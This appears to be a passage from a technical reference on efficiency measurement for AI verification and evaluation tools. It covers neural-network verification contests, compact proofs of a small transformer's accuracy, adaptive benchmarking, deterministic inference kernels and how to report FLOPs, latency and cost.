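The tool developers give that figure in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a report on an annual contest whose rules address several of these problems. Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost:

| Machine | CPU cores (virtual) | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
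| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |

A team whose search can't use a GPU can therefore spend the same money on CPU cores. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound tool, came second, both running on the g5 machine. PyRAT came third using the 64-core machine, ahead of two tools whose teams had chosen a GPU. A GPU is not essential, though 64 cores allow far more parallel work than the 8 in the search-order papers.

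Every problem has a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers time each tool on trivial networks to measure its start-up overhead, and adjust the limits accordingly. Otherwise a tool that takes several seconds to load its libraries would lose easy problems for reasons unrelated to verification. Teams must finalise their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test problems.

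A correct answer earns 10 points and a timeout earns none. Until 2024 a faster answer could earn extra points, but in 2025 an answer after one second counted as much as one just before the limit. The ranking now measures how many problems a tool solves in the time allowed, so a method that halves the running time gains points only on problems that previously narrowly timed out, even though users would also wait less for easy proofs.

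A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct ones earn. Deng and colleagues had to leave one fast tool, auto_LiRPA, out of their comparison because it wrongly declared some images robust when other programs had found counterexamples. The tool's mathematical method was sound, but its code for few-pixel attacks assumed that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, which wasn't true of every network in the test.

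### Compact proofs for a model that finds the largest number

Robustness proofs cover the neighbourhood of one image. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. They use knowledge of the model's internal mechanism to shorten the proof, and state the saving both as a growth rate and in FLOPs.

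In their task, Max-of-K, the model reads K whole numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiment, the numbers run from 0 to 63 and K is 4, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward layer and 32-dimensional activations. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies, which gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average.

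The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, so the largest number in the input dominates. The head then copies that number to the output.

The brute-force proof does not use this mechanism and runs the model on every input. A second proof, called cubic, treats the attention head and the direct path around it separately. It only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on an input if it is right on every such sequence made from the input's numbers with the same largest and last numbers. For each combination of numbers, the proof assumes the least favourable order. It also computes the products of the model's weight matrices once and reuses them.

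Sub-cubic proofs also avoid looping over all combinations of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of each number, and they assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In the table, v is the number of possible tokens (64), k is the length of the input (4), and d is the width of the activations (32). The FLOP counts are rounded to the nearest power of two.

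| Proof | Growth of computation | Estimated FLOPs | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² (4.2 million) | 67.5% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer FLOPs than brute force, but it proves only that the error rate is at most 4.7%. Brute force shows that the true rate is 0.08%.

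### Estimating the time for brute force

Gross and colleagues don't list running times in their comparison of the proofs. They report that the cubic proof gave bounds for inputs of 5, 10 and 20 numbers in under two minutes, but it is unclear whether that covers one model or all 151. All their experiments together used no GPUs and less than 1,000 CPU-hours, so the brute-force proof took at most about 6.6 CPU-hours per model on average.

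A GPU could run the computation much faster. The published estimate of 2⁴⁷ FLOPs is 8.4 million per input, but the model's dimensions imply only about 50,000, even if it computes every position in the sequence. Gross and colleagues estimated FLOPs by running their code on dummy arrays that record only shapes, so the larger figure may include work that an efficient program would skip.

At 50,000 FLOPs per input, the whole proof needs about 0.86 trillion FLOPs. An H100 can do that in 14 milliseconds at the 60 TFLOP/s it reaches outside its Tensor Cores. Moving the data takes longer. If each kernel writes its results to main memory in 32-bit precision, the GPU moves about 10 kilobytes per input, or 170 gigabytes in total, which takes 50 milliseconds. Using the published FLOP count instead gives 2.3 seconds. The next table extends both estimates to longer inputs.

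| Length of input | Possible inputs | Time based on the model's dimensions | Time based on published FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 million | 0.05 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 | 1.1 billion | 4 s | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 1.2 billion billion | 270 years | 41,000 years |

The cubic proof's 34 million FLOPs would take the same GPU 0.6 microseconds, less than it takes to start one kernel. Its actual time depends on how the program is written. If the program runs 200 kernels of 5 microseconds each, the proof takes 1 millisecond, which for inputs of four numbers is 50 times as fast as the lower estimate for brute force. But if the program loops in Python over all 4,096 pairs of largest and last numbers and starts ten such kernels for each pair, the proof takes 0.2 seconds, four times as long as that estimate, despite the millionfold saving in arithmetic.

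These details stop mattering at slightly greater lengths, because each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64. A cubic proof that takes 0.2 seconds is faster than brute force by length five. Even one that took the full two minutes would be faster at length five or six, because brute force needs about 5 minutes for six numbers by the lower estimate. For 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% accuracy. Unlike the advantage of a lower exponent for matrix multiplication, this asymptotic advantage takes effect at very small sizes.

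The step from cubic to sub-cubic proofs is much less useful at the sizes tested. It removes another 94% of the FLOPs, but the cubic proof's arithmetic already takes less than a microsecond, so a GPU program would save almost no time, and the guarantee falls from 95.3% to 70.2%. Simplifying the attention calculation as well is meant to help larger models, because it replaces a term that grows with v²d with one that grows with vd², but with v at 64 and d at 32 it increased the estimated FLOPs.

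The FLOP count also leaves out some of the work in these shorter proofs. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by importance. Gross and colleagues count the computation needed to check a decomposition, but not the computation needed to find it. This makes sense for measuring proof length, since a reader can check the result without repeating the search, but it makes the count a poor guide to how long the program runs.

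They care most about proof length because they want to test whether researchers understand a model, on the theory that a good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, recommends compact proofs for the same purpose, whatever method produced the explanation. FLOPs are a reasonable measure of proof length because they don't depend on the programmer's skill with GPUs.

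Loose error bounds are a harder problem than slow kernels for certifying larger models with compact proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified three weight matrices separately, each error was small, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing about accuracy. A model with many layers has many more places for such errors to build up.

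## Adaptive benchmarks that ask fewer questions one after another

A verifier that picks each subproblem based on the last result can do less work and still take longer. The same can happen when testing a model's abilities. A benchmark is a set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. AI companies and government institutes run many benchmarks on a new model, partly to find out whether it has dangerous skills. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each. Asking every question five times takes a million model calls.

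An adaptive test needs far fewer questions because the program chooses each one based on the earlier answers, as in some computerised school exams. But it can't choose a question until it has the previous answer, so the GPU has little to batch.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how much a question can reveal. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question three numbers, a, b and c. The probability of a correct answer is

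p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, for example by guessing. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. Most language models have abilities between −3 and 3, and an average model is near 0.

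Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down the ability:

I(θ) = p′(θ)² / (p(θ)(1 − p(θ)))

where p′ is the slope of the probability curve. Take a question with four options, so that c = 0.25, and with a = 2 and b = 0. For a model of ability 0, the information is 0.6. For a model of ability 2, which almost always answers correctly, it is only 0.05. For a model of ability −2 it is 0.004, because most of that model's correct answers are lucky guesses. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

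In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use these formulas in ATLAS, a method they first released in November 2025. The ability estimate starts at 0, and the first question is the one whose difficulty is closest to 0. After each answer, the program updates the estimate, computes the information of every remaining question and picks one at random from the five with the most. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, but always asks between 30 and 500 questions.

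HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, has 5,600 questions after filtering. With a threshold of 0.1, ATLAS used 41 of them on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 randomly chosen questions. Part of ATLAS's error comes from using different statistical methods for the short test and the full one. When Li and colleagues used the same method for both, the average error fell to 0.087. Converted back to a percentage of correct answers, the estimates were off by 2.0 percentage points.

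### Waves and rounds

Suppose a server can handle 256 requests at once. It gets through the full test's 5,600 questions in 22 waves, while the adaptive test takes 41 rounds of one question each. The adaptive test is faster only if a round takes less than 22/41, or about 54%, as long as a wave. It takes almost twice as long as the full test if a round takes as long as a wave, and the time of about 14 waves if a round takes a third as long.

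Either way, the model processes about 99% fewer tokens, and a tester who pays per token has a bill about 99% smaller. A tester who rents a GPU by the hour pays for the time the test takes, including any idle capacity that other jobs don't use.

The length of a round depends on what the model has to do. Suppose Qwen-2.5-7B writes out its answers on an H100, as in Chen's measurements. With 2,048-token texts, a step takes at least 4.6 milliseconds for one request. Each additional request adds a 117-megabyte key-value cache, so a step for 256 requests takes at least 13.5 milliseconds. A round then takes about a third as long as a wave. With 256-token texts, the caches add little time and a round takes 80% as long as a wave, so the adaptive test is slower.

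The adaptive test does much better if the model only reads each question and scores the options. If a question and its options come to 400 tokens, the full benchmark takes at least 34 seconds at the H100's peak speed. The 41 adaptive questions take a quarter of a second, since a single question has enough tokens to keep the Tensor Cores busy.

However, ATLAS takes far longer than that to choose the questions. The selection loop took 75.5 seconds per model on HellaSwag, or 1.8 seconds per question. Li and colleagues replayed answers from a public leaderboard, so this excludes the time to run the model. Computing the information of 5,600 questions takes perhaps a few hundred thousand FLOPs, which a CPU can do in well under a millisecond, so better software could remove most of the delay. As published, though, ATLAS takes more than twice as long to choose 41 questions as this model would need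 to answer all 5,600 at peak speed.

HellaSwag is also where adaptive testing looks best, because it has the most questions to skip. The table assumes 256 simultaneous requests and a threshold of 0.1.

| Benchmark | All questions | Waves | Adaptive rounds | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 22 | 41 | 75.5 s |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 6 | 70 | 45.7 s |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 5 | 70 | 41.0 s |
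| ARC | 839 | 4 | 89 | 31.0 s |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 3 | 48 | 16.0 s |

On ARC, a set of science questions, the adaptive test uses 89% fewer questions than the full test but needs 22 times as many steps. Even if each step took only a third as long as a step in the full test, the adaptive test would take more than seven times as long.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that sequential rounds increase wall-clock time. It adds that adaptive tests give each model different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. On HellaSwag, pairs of models tested by ATLAS shared only about 11% of their questions on average, so comparing two models relies on the questions' estimated difficulties being right for both.

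### Blocks, parallel tests and fixed subsets

A simple remedy is to choose questions in blocks. A program that picks eight at a time could ask 48 questions in six rounds. It would choose seven of the eight without the answers to earlier questions in the same block, so it may need a few extra questions. Early in the test, though, the ability estimate is too rough for careful selection to matter much. Human exams have long used a similar design, called multistage testing.

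Testing many models together keeps the hardware busy, because one model can answer while the program selects another's next question. But different models don't share weights, so the GPU can't batch their requests, and no single model's result arrives sooner. Running many adaptive tests on the same model works better, because their requests share weights and can be batched. Li and colleagues treat the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, as separate tests. If all 57 ran at once, the GPU could batch up to 57 requests in each round.

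Fixed subsets avoid the rounds. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method, selects 97 HellaSwag questions in advance, which fit in a single wave. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its ability estimates had an average error of 0.198, worse than ATLAS's, but its accuracy estimates were off by only 1.9 points. Two fixed subsets from another method, MetaBench, did much worse on HellaSwag, with average ability errors of 0.514 and 1.570.

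Comparing only the number of questions overstates the adaptive test's advantage over a random sample. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Scaling the results for 100 random questions up to 256 gives an estimated ability error of about 0.15 and an accuracy error of about 1.5 points. The larger sample would therefore do about as well as the adaptive test or slightly better, and it would run in one wave instead of 41 rounds, though it would use six times as many tokens.

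| HellaSwag test | Questions | Rounds or waves | Time, in full waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,600 | 22 | 22 |
| Adaptive, one at a time | 41 | 41 | 14–41 |
| Adaptive, blocks of eight | 48 (assumed) | 6 | 2–6 |
| Random sample | 256 | 1 | 1 |

The ranges in the last column assume that a small round takes between a third of a wave and a whole one.

Ling and colleagues also describe TailoredBench, a compromise that needs only two rounds. It first gives every model the same small set of questions, then finds earlier models that gave similar answers and uses those models' records to choose one larger batch, which the program can send all at once.

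### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Other methods decide only when to stop, not which questions to ask. Pilditch's program, optstop, released in August 2026, is meant for evaluations that ask each question several times because a model's answers vary. It uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a range that contains the model's true score with 97% probability, given the answers so far and its statistical assumptions. By default, it stops when this range is narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.05 means the range extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. The program can also stop if the range stops shrinking before it reaches the chosen width.

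Pilditch measures the saving in planned trials, where one trial is one attempt at one question. Nine test settings each had about 2,000 planned trials, with 200 questions asked ten times each. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where the program would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average.

Running fewer trials doesn't shorten the test in the same proportion. With 256 requests at once, 2,000 trials take eight waves. In the best setting, the program could stop after 54 trials, but the server would already have started all 256 in the first wave. The test would take one wave instead of eight, and unless the program cancelled the unfinished requests, it would save 87% of the trials rather than 97%. In a live test, the stopping rule was met at trial 247, but the evaluation ended at trial 259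 because some requests were already running.

This kind of stopping still suits a GPU better than choosing questions one by one, because the program recalculates the range only at intervals and the server can process many trials between checks. Each recalculation draws thousands of random samples from the statistical model, so checking very often would slow the test down.

The saving depends heavily on the precision required. In one group of three tests with 1,500 planned trials in total, reaching a width of 0.2 took 117 trials and reaching 0.05 took 608. The saving would also be smaller for evaluations that ask each question only once or twice.

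For dangerous skills, stopping early risks missing rare successes. A model that fails 50 times in a row may still succeed once in every 200 attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the test runs longer. The ranges can also be too narrow. In simulations of yes-or-no scoring, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

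### Calibration and start-up

ATLAS requires estimates of every question's difficulty, discrimination and floor before it can test a model. Li and colleagues estimated these for HellaSwag from 19.4 million answers, given by 3,467 models to all 5,600 questions. These answers were already public, but for a new or secret benchmark someone would have to produce them. Each adaptive test saves 5,559 answers, so a calibration of that size would reduce the total number of answers only after about 3,500 models had been tested.

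Calibration can use fewer models. Fluid Benchmarking, a similar method from 2025, used 102. On a benchmark of this size, it would take 103 tests to make up for the compute used in that calibration, which is still a lot for a company that wants to test a few versions of its own model. Optstop has an advantage here because it needs no calibration.

Calibration also becomes outdated. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. The problem is worse with much stronger models because every question is easy for them, and easy questions provide so little information that no selection method can measure these models precisely with a few dozen questions.

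Starting the serving engine also takes the same time for 41 questions as for 5,600. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) measured the startup time of vLLM, the engine used in several of the probe experiments. Version 0.10 took 20.3 seconds to start with a 3-billion-weight Llama model on an H100. In that time it loaded its software libraries, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the weights, then compiled the model, measured how much memory it could use for the key-value cache, and recorded CUDA graphs.

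Most of this work runs on the CPU and usually keeps only one or two cores fully busy. Replacing the H100 with an L40S, a cheaper GPU, made almost no difference except when recording graphs, where the H100 was 1.2 times as fast. Loading previously compiled code took 3 to 6 seconds, depending on the model, while compiling and saving it took 11 to 21 seconds. These times exclude downloading the model and starting its container or virtual machine.

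In the earlier example, where Qwen-2.5-7B only scores answer options, a 20-second engine start would bring the full benchmark to about 55 seconds. The adaptive test would take 96 seconds, including the time to select questions. Even if selection took no time, the adaptive test would be only 2.7 times as fast, despite asking 137 times fewer questions. A tester who runs many benchmarks on one model can start the engine once and spread the delay over all of them.

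### Identical answers at every batch size

Evaluators often want a test to give the same result each time they run it. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next token doesn't guarantee this, because the answer can depend on how many other requests the server is processing.

The cause is rounding. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and the order of addition affects the last digits. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 becomes 1,000, so adding two fours one at a time changes nothing. Adding the fours together first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The fastest way to divide a sum among the GPU's cores depends on the batch size, so serving engines switch kernels as the load changes, which changes the order of addition. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the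 rest of the answer may then differ.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in SGLang by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K at three levels of load. The text of the model's answers changed on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the effect on an ordinary benchmark score is small.

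An adaptive test is more sensitive, because one changed answer can change every later question. ATLAS asks about 70 GSM8K questions. If each had the same 2.5% chance of a changed answer, 83% of repeated tests would contain at least one. (ATLAS also picks among the five best questions at random, so a repeat needs the same random seed.)

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a set of them in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. SGLang's developers later combined them with CUDA graphs and reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

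Deterministic kernels do essentially the same arithmetic as ordinary ones but with less parallelism. For example, when only a few requests are running, a fast attention kernel splits one long text among many cores and combines the results. According to Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM don't split the text, which can leave cores idle. This matters most when there are few requests on long texts, as in an adaptive test that asks one long question at a time.

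Later measurements showed larger losses in some situations. *LLM-42* (2026) added one request that needed reproducible output to ten that did not. The engine then ran the whole batch with the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard version, and that serving throughput fell by up to 74%.

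Both papers propose ways to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates text with them, recomputes the tokens in a fixed order and rolls back if the results differ. *CoRun* pads batches to a constant size. Most fast kernels compute the same result for a request wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape, so keeping the shape constant removes most of the variation. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise fixes the batch size and layout for the requests that need protection.

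Detent, from November 2026, comes closest to normal speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change mainly because the engine switches between kernels. Their system finds the few values that control this choice and fixes them before serving begins. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, each running on four H100s, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the ordinary engine. The engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the highest ratios come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slower mode could answer them, so the queue kept growing.

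Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic, which takes about 10 to 20 minutes per workload. With settings tuned for short chats, Detent took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with settings tuned for those documents. The settings also affect the output. On GSM8K, Detent gave identical text at the two higher loads, where its settings added numbers in the same order, but its settings for the lowest load used a different order and could change the text. Reproducing a result exactly therefore requires the same model, engine version, GPU type and count, and Detent settings.

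## Which efficiency measures to report

No single number can show whether a tool is efficient, because that depends on whether its user is short of time, memory, money or electricity. A probe can need a million times fewer FLOPs than a text monitor and still slow a chatbot down, and an adaptive test can use 99% fewer questions and still take longer to finish.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
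|---|---|---|
| Counted FLOPs | Arithmetic the method needs on paper | Data movement, idle time, wasted work in the program |
| Executed FLOPs | Arithmetic the chip performs | Data movement, idle time |
| Bytes moved | Shortest possible time for memory-bound work | Arithmetic limits, launch delays |
| Peak memory | Whether the job fits on a GPU | Speed |
| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | How many GPUs the job occupies |
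| Throughput | Work finished per second | How long any one request waits |
| Median latency | The typical wait | The slowest requests |
| 99th-percentile latency | The wait that 1 request in 100 exceeds | The typical wait |
| GPU-hours | How much hardware time the job uses | The speed and price of that hardware |
| Money | What the user pays | Anything that prices don't reflect, such as delay |
| Energy | Electricity used | Delay, the price of the hardware |

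Throughput and latency are easy to confuse. A machine that finishes a batch of 100 inputs in one second has a throughput of 100 inputs per second and a latency of one second. Averaging the total time over the number of tokens can also hide a long wait. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia et al., 2025) gives the example of two requests that each wait 10 seconds before the model starts, then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. The average is 1.02 seconds per token for a 10-token answer and 0.03 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, although both users had the same unacceptable wait.

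Energy use needs its own measurement. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) tested language models that analyse code. FLOPs and energy use rose together on one of its two tasks but were uncorrelated on the other, and the paper recommends running time as a better stand-in for energy use. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) rules out parameter count as a stand-in. Many GPUs report their power use, so researchers often don't need one.

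### The argument over FLOPs

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for FLOPs. Schwartz and colleagues worried that AI researchers cared about accuracy and ignored the computation behind it. In their sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75% to 90% of the papers from each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. They wanted a measure of efficiency that would stay the same across laboratories, years and machines. Running time and electricity use both depend on the hardware, and running time also depends on whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the hardware, but models differ in how much computation they use per parameter. FLOPs follow from the design of the model, so anyone can calculate them and get the same answer.

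Safety researchers can also count FLOPs before writing any fast code, which lets them drop a hopeless idea early. Comparing FLOPs also avoids penalising a small team without a GPU kernel specialist. A timing depends on both the idea and the engineering, and the engineering can matter more. Agrawal and colleagues cite NanoFlow, a system for running language models whose developers reported 1.91 times the throughput of earlier systems. When the developers tested the parts separately, the core idea contributed only 16%, and general software improvements accounted for most of the gain.

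The case against reporting FLOPs is that they predict running time badly. Dehghani and colleagues compared a deep and a wide vision transformer that needed 4.43 and 4.44 billion FLOPs per image, but the deep one took 0.64 milliseconds and the wide one 0.35. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs ignore memory and that two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work. They argue that the field should give credit for unusually good implementations.

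*Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) calls FLOPs hardware-dependent because it uses the term for executed FLOPs, which a processor's built-in counters record and which change with the compiler. *Green AI* uses it for counted FLOPs, so the two papers don't contradict each other, though they seem to.

FLOP counts are a useful first filter, but a researcher who has no implementation yet can do better by also counting the bytes moved to and from memory. For an SAE's sparse decoder, the roofline model shows that a 512-fold cut in FLOPs may make the decoder only 1.7 times as fast. This calculation takes a few more lines than the FLOP count and requires choosing a chip, but its result doesn't depend on programming skill either.

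Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available efficiency measure and plotting model quality against each. Since nobody can time a model on all hardware, they also advise limiting claims of efficiency to the exact setup tested. Reporting every measure prevents authors from choosing the most flattering one, but it doesn't help a reader decide which measure matters when the curves conflict.

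### Convolution layers with equal FLOPs

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an earlier test of how well FLOPs predict time. They used convolution layers, which slide a small grid of weights, also called a kernel, over an image. (This kernel has nothing to do with GPU kernels.) For a grid of K by K weights and an image of W by H positions, the count is

FLOPs = 2 · K² · C_in · C_out · W · H

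where C_in and C_out are the numbers of values per position before and after the layer, called channels. A larger grid on a smaller image can therefore need the same number of FLOPs as a small grid on a large image.

Barba Roque and Cruz timed such combinations on an RTX 4090, averaging 2,000 runs for each. Among layers with equal FLOPs, the time rose steadily as the grid grew and the image shrank, because a GPU can work on many image positions in parallel more easily than on the entries of one grid. With 150 channels, however, the time suddenly fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the grid exceeded 19 by 19. Above that size, the layer ran faster than one with 100 channels, which needs less than half as many FLOPs.

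Small changes in a layer's size could greatly affect its running time. In one test, the time jumped when the number of output channels reached 257, 385 and 513. Each is one more than a multiple of 128, so the jumps probably occur because the GPU has to start another tile for a single extra channel. Layers whose channel count was a multiple of 4 ran 17–20% faster than layers with neighbouring counts.

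The earlier study was Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*. It proposed a correction called α-FLOPs, which estimates the time as

T = α · FLOPs, with α = ((S_K + β(S − S_K)) / S)^γ

Here S is the number of image positions, and S_K starts at 1 and grows slowly with the grid. β and γ come from fitting the formula to timings on a particular GPU. A small β means each additional position adds little time, because the GPU processes it alongside the others.

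Barba Roque and Cruz fitted the formula to their own GPU. It worked well in one experiment, with errors of 2% to 13% of the range of measured times. In most of the others it predicted times that were far too short, with errors of up to 82%. The correction depends only on the sizes of the image and the grid, but on the RTX 4090 the number of channels also strongly affected the running time.

The formula may have failed because GPUs have changed since the original tests, which ran on a laptop GPU from 2019. But the original paper doesn't state which software library or driver it used, or which timings went into the fit. Its published code also multiplies the result by 0.0375 without explanation. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at these details, so they can't separate the effect of new hardware from that of their guesses. The original study also timed only about 32 of the 650 sizes in some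 tests, too few to reveal most of the jumps. Its central finding, that the same number of FLOPs can take different amounts of time, did hold up.

### Measures for four decisions

For a researcher with one GPU, peak memory is the most important measure, because a method that doesn't fit can't run. The next most useful is the wall-clock time of the whole experiment at the largest batch that fits. Recomputing intermediate results in an SAE to save memory adds FLOPs and made each training step 1.39 times as long in chanind-goodfire's tests, but it is worthwhile for someone who could not otherwise train the SAE.

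A company that adds a monitor to live traffic needs to know how much longer its users will wait. This requires measuring median and 99th-percentile latency at the expected load, separately for the first token and for later ones. The company also needs to know the throughput the engine can sustain with the monitor on, because latency near full load is hard to interpret. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, compared the serving engines vLLM and SGLang on one L4 GPU. At one load near saturation, the engines' throughput differed by only 4.6%, but their median time to first token differed by a factor of 12.3.

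A monitor that lowers throughput by a few percent may add almost no delay on a quiet server but a very large one on a full server, where requests can arrive faster than the engine handles them. Suppose 100 requests arrive per second and the engine can handle 95.6. The queue grows by 4.4 requests per second, so after ten minutes 2,640 requests are waiting and a new one waits about 28 seconds. After twenty minutes, the wait has doubled. The measured latency therefore depends mostly on how long the test has been running.

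The program that sends the test requests can add delay too. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, found that widely used load-testing tools run as a single Python process. At high request rates, requests queue inside the tool, which counts that delay as the engine's.

An evaluator with a deadline should look at wall-clock time from launching the software to the final score. The number of questions matters much less than the number of rounds that must run one after another. If more GPUs are available, the evaluator also needs to know whether the method can use them.

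An evaluator with a budget needs the price per result. On rented hardware, that is the GPU-hours each result takes multiplied by the hourly price, so the GPU with the lowest hourly price may not give the lowest price per result. In *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*, Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali (2026) ran the same model on two Amazon machines that rented for $1.86 and $3.36 an hour. With 100 simultaneous requests, the more expensive machine had about twice the throughput, so each request cost 12% less. With five, the two machines cost almost the same per request. Each result comes from a single measurement, so small differences like the one at five requests may be noise.

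### A short reporting standard

The following standard is this reference's own synthesis, and no organisation has adopted it. It asks the developer of a tool to report:

1. End-to-end time compared with a tuned baseline at equal quality
2. The same comparison over a range of batch sizes
3. Peak memory and the largest batch that fits
4. Hardware, software versions and settings
5. FLOPs, marked as counted or executed
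6. Fixed costs, such as start-up, calibration and training
7. The size at which the method overtakes its baseline

The first measure to report is end-to-end time, because it includes every delay the user experiences, even those the developer didn't think of. The baseline used for comparison needs as much tuning as the new method. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 62 systems that serve many fine-tuned variants of one model. In 27 of the papers, the baseline was called "vLLM", but the name referred to at least five different setups. Reported throughput gains ranged from a few percent to 57.9-fold, and nobody can rank the systems from these numbers.

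Default settings don't make a comparison fair either. Anwar and Keshvadi first ran SGLang and vLLM with their default settings. On their GPU, SGLang split long prompts into pieces so that other requests could continue in between (chunked prefill), but the vLLM version they tested did not. Matching this setting removed 78% of the throughput gap at the load where the gap was largest. People who benchmark these engines usually attribute such gaps to how SGLang stores earlier tokens.

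The comparison also has to be at equal quality, because a method can be made arbitrarily fast if accuracy doesn't matter. On one task, attribution patching's speedup over exact patching fell from 464 times to 2.3 times when the permitted error shrank from 2% to 0.5%. Dehghani and colleagues add that the claim "almost as good with much less training" is valid only if the older method has been tuned for short training. For a monitor, equal quality could mean catching the same share of harmful conversations at the same false-alarm rate.

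Developers need to report results at a range of batch sizes because the fastest option at one size can be slower at another. Akre and colleagues compared two serving engines, vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, at default settings. TensorRT-LLM had 35% more throughput with one request at a time, but vLLM had 19% more with 100. They also tested speculative decoding, in which the software drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. On vLLM, it gave 2.16 times the throughput with one request but only 0.80 times with 64, so a test using only single requests would have missed the slowdown. Developers should also repeat each timing and report the spread, because the performance of rented GPUs varies between sessions.

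Memory is listed separately because it limits the batch size and therefore the speed. Reporting the largest batch size lets readers with smaller GPUs judge whether their hardware can run the faster batch sizes.

Software versions affect quality as well as speed. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that changing only the software that runs a model could shift its benchmark score by up to 16.6 percentage points. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, moved by 8.9 points on identical weights in the same study. Only about 36% of the papers the study examined that released no code named the software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) recommends disclosing the software, its version and all the settings for generating text. Those settings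 should come from the software's start-up log, because the software sets some of them based on the GPU and the maximum text length.

Labeling FLOPs as either counted or executed would have prevented the dispute over the Switch SAE's scaling curves. A large difference between the two numbers shows how much programming a method still needs, and is not a reason to reject it.

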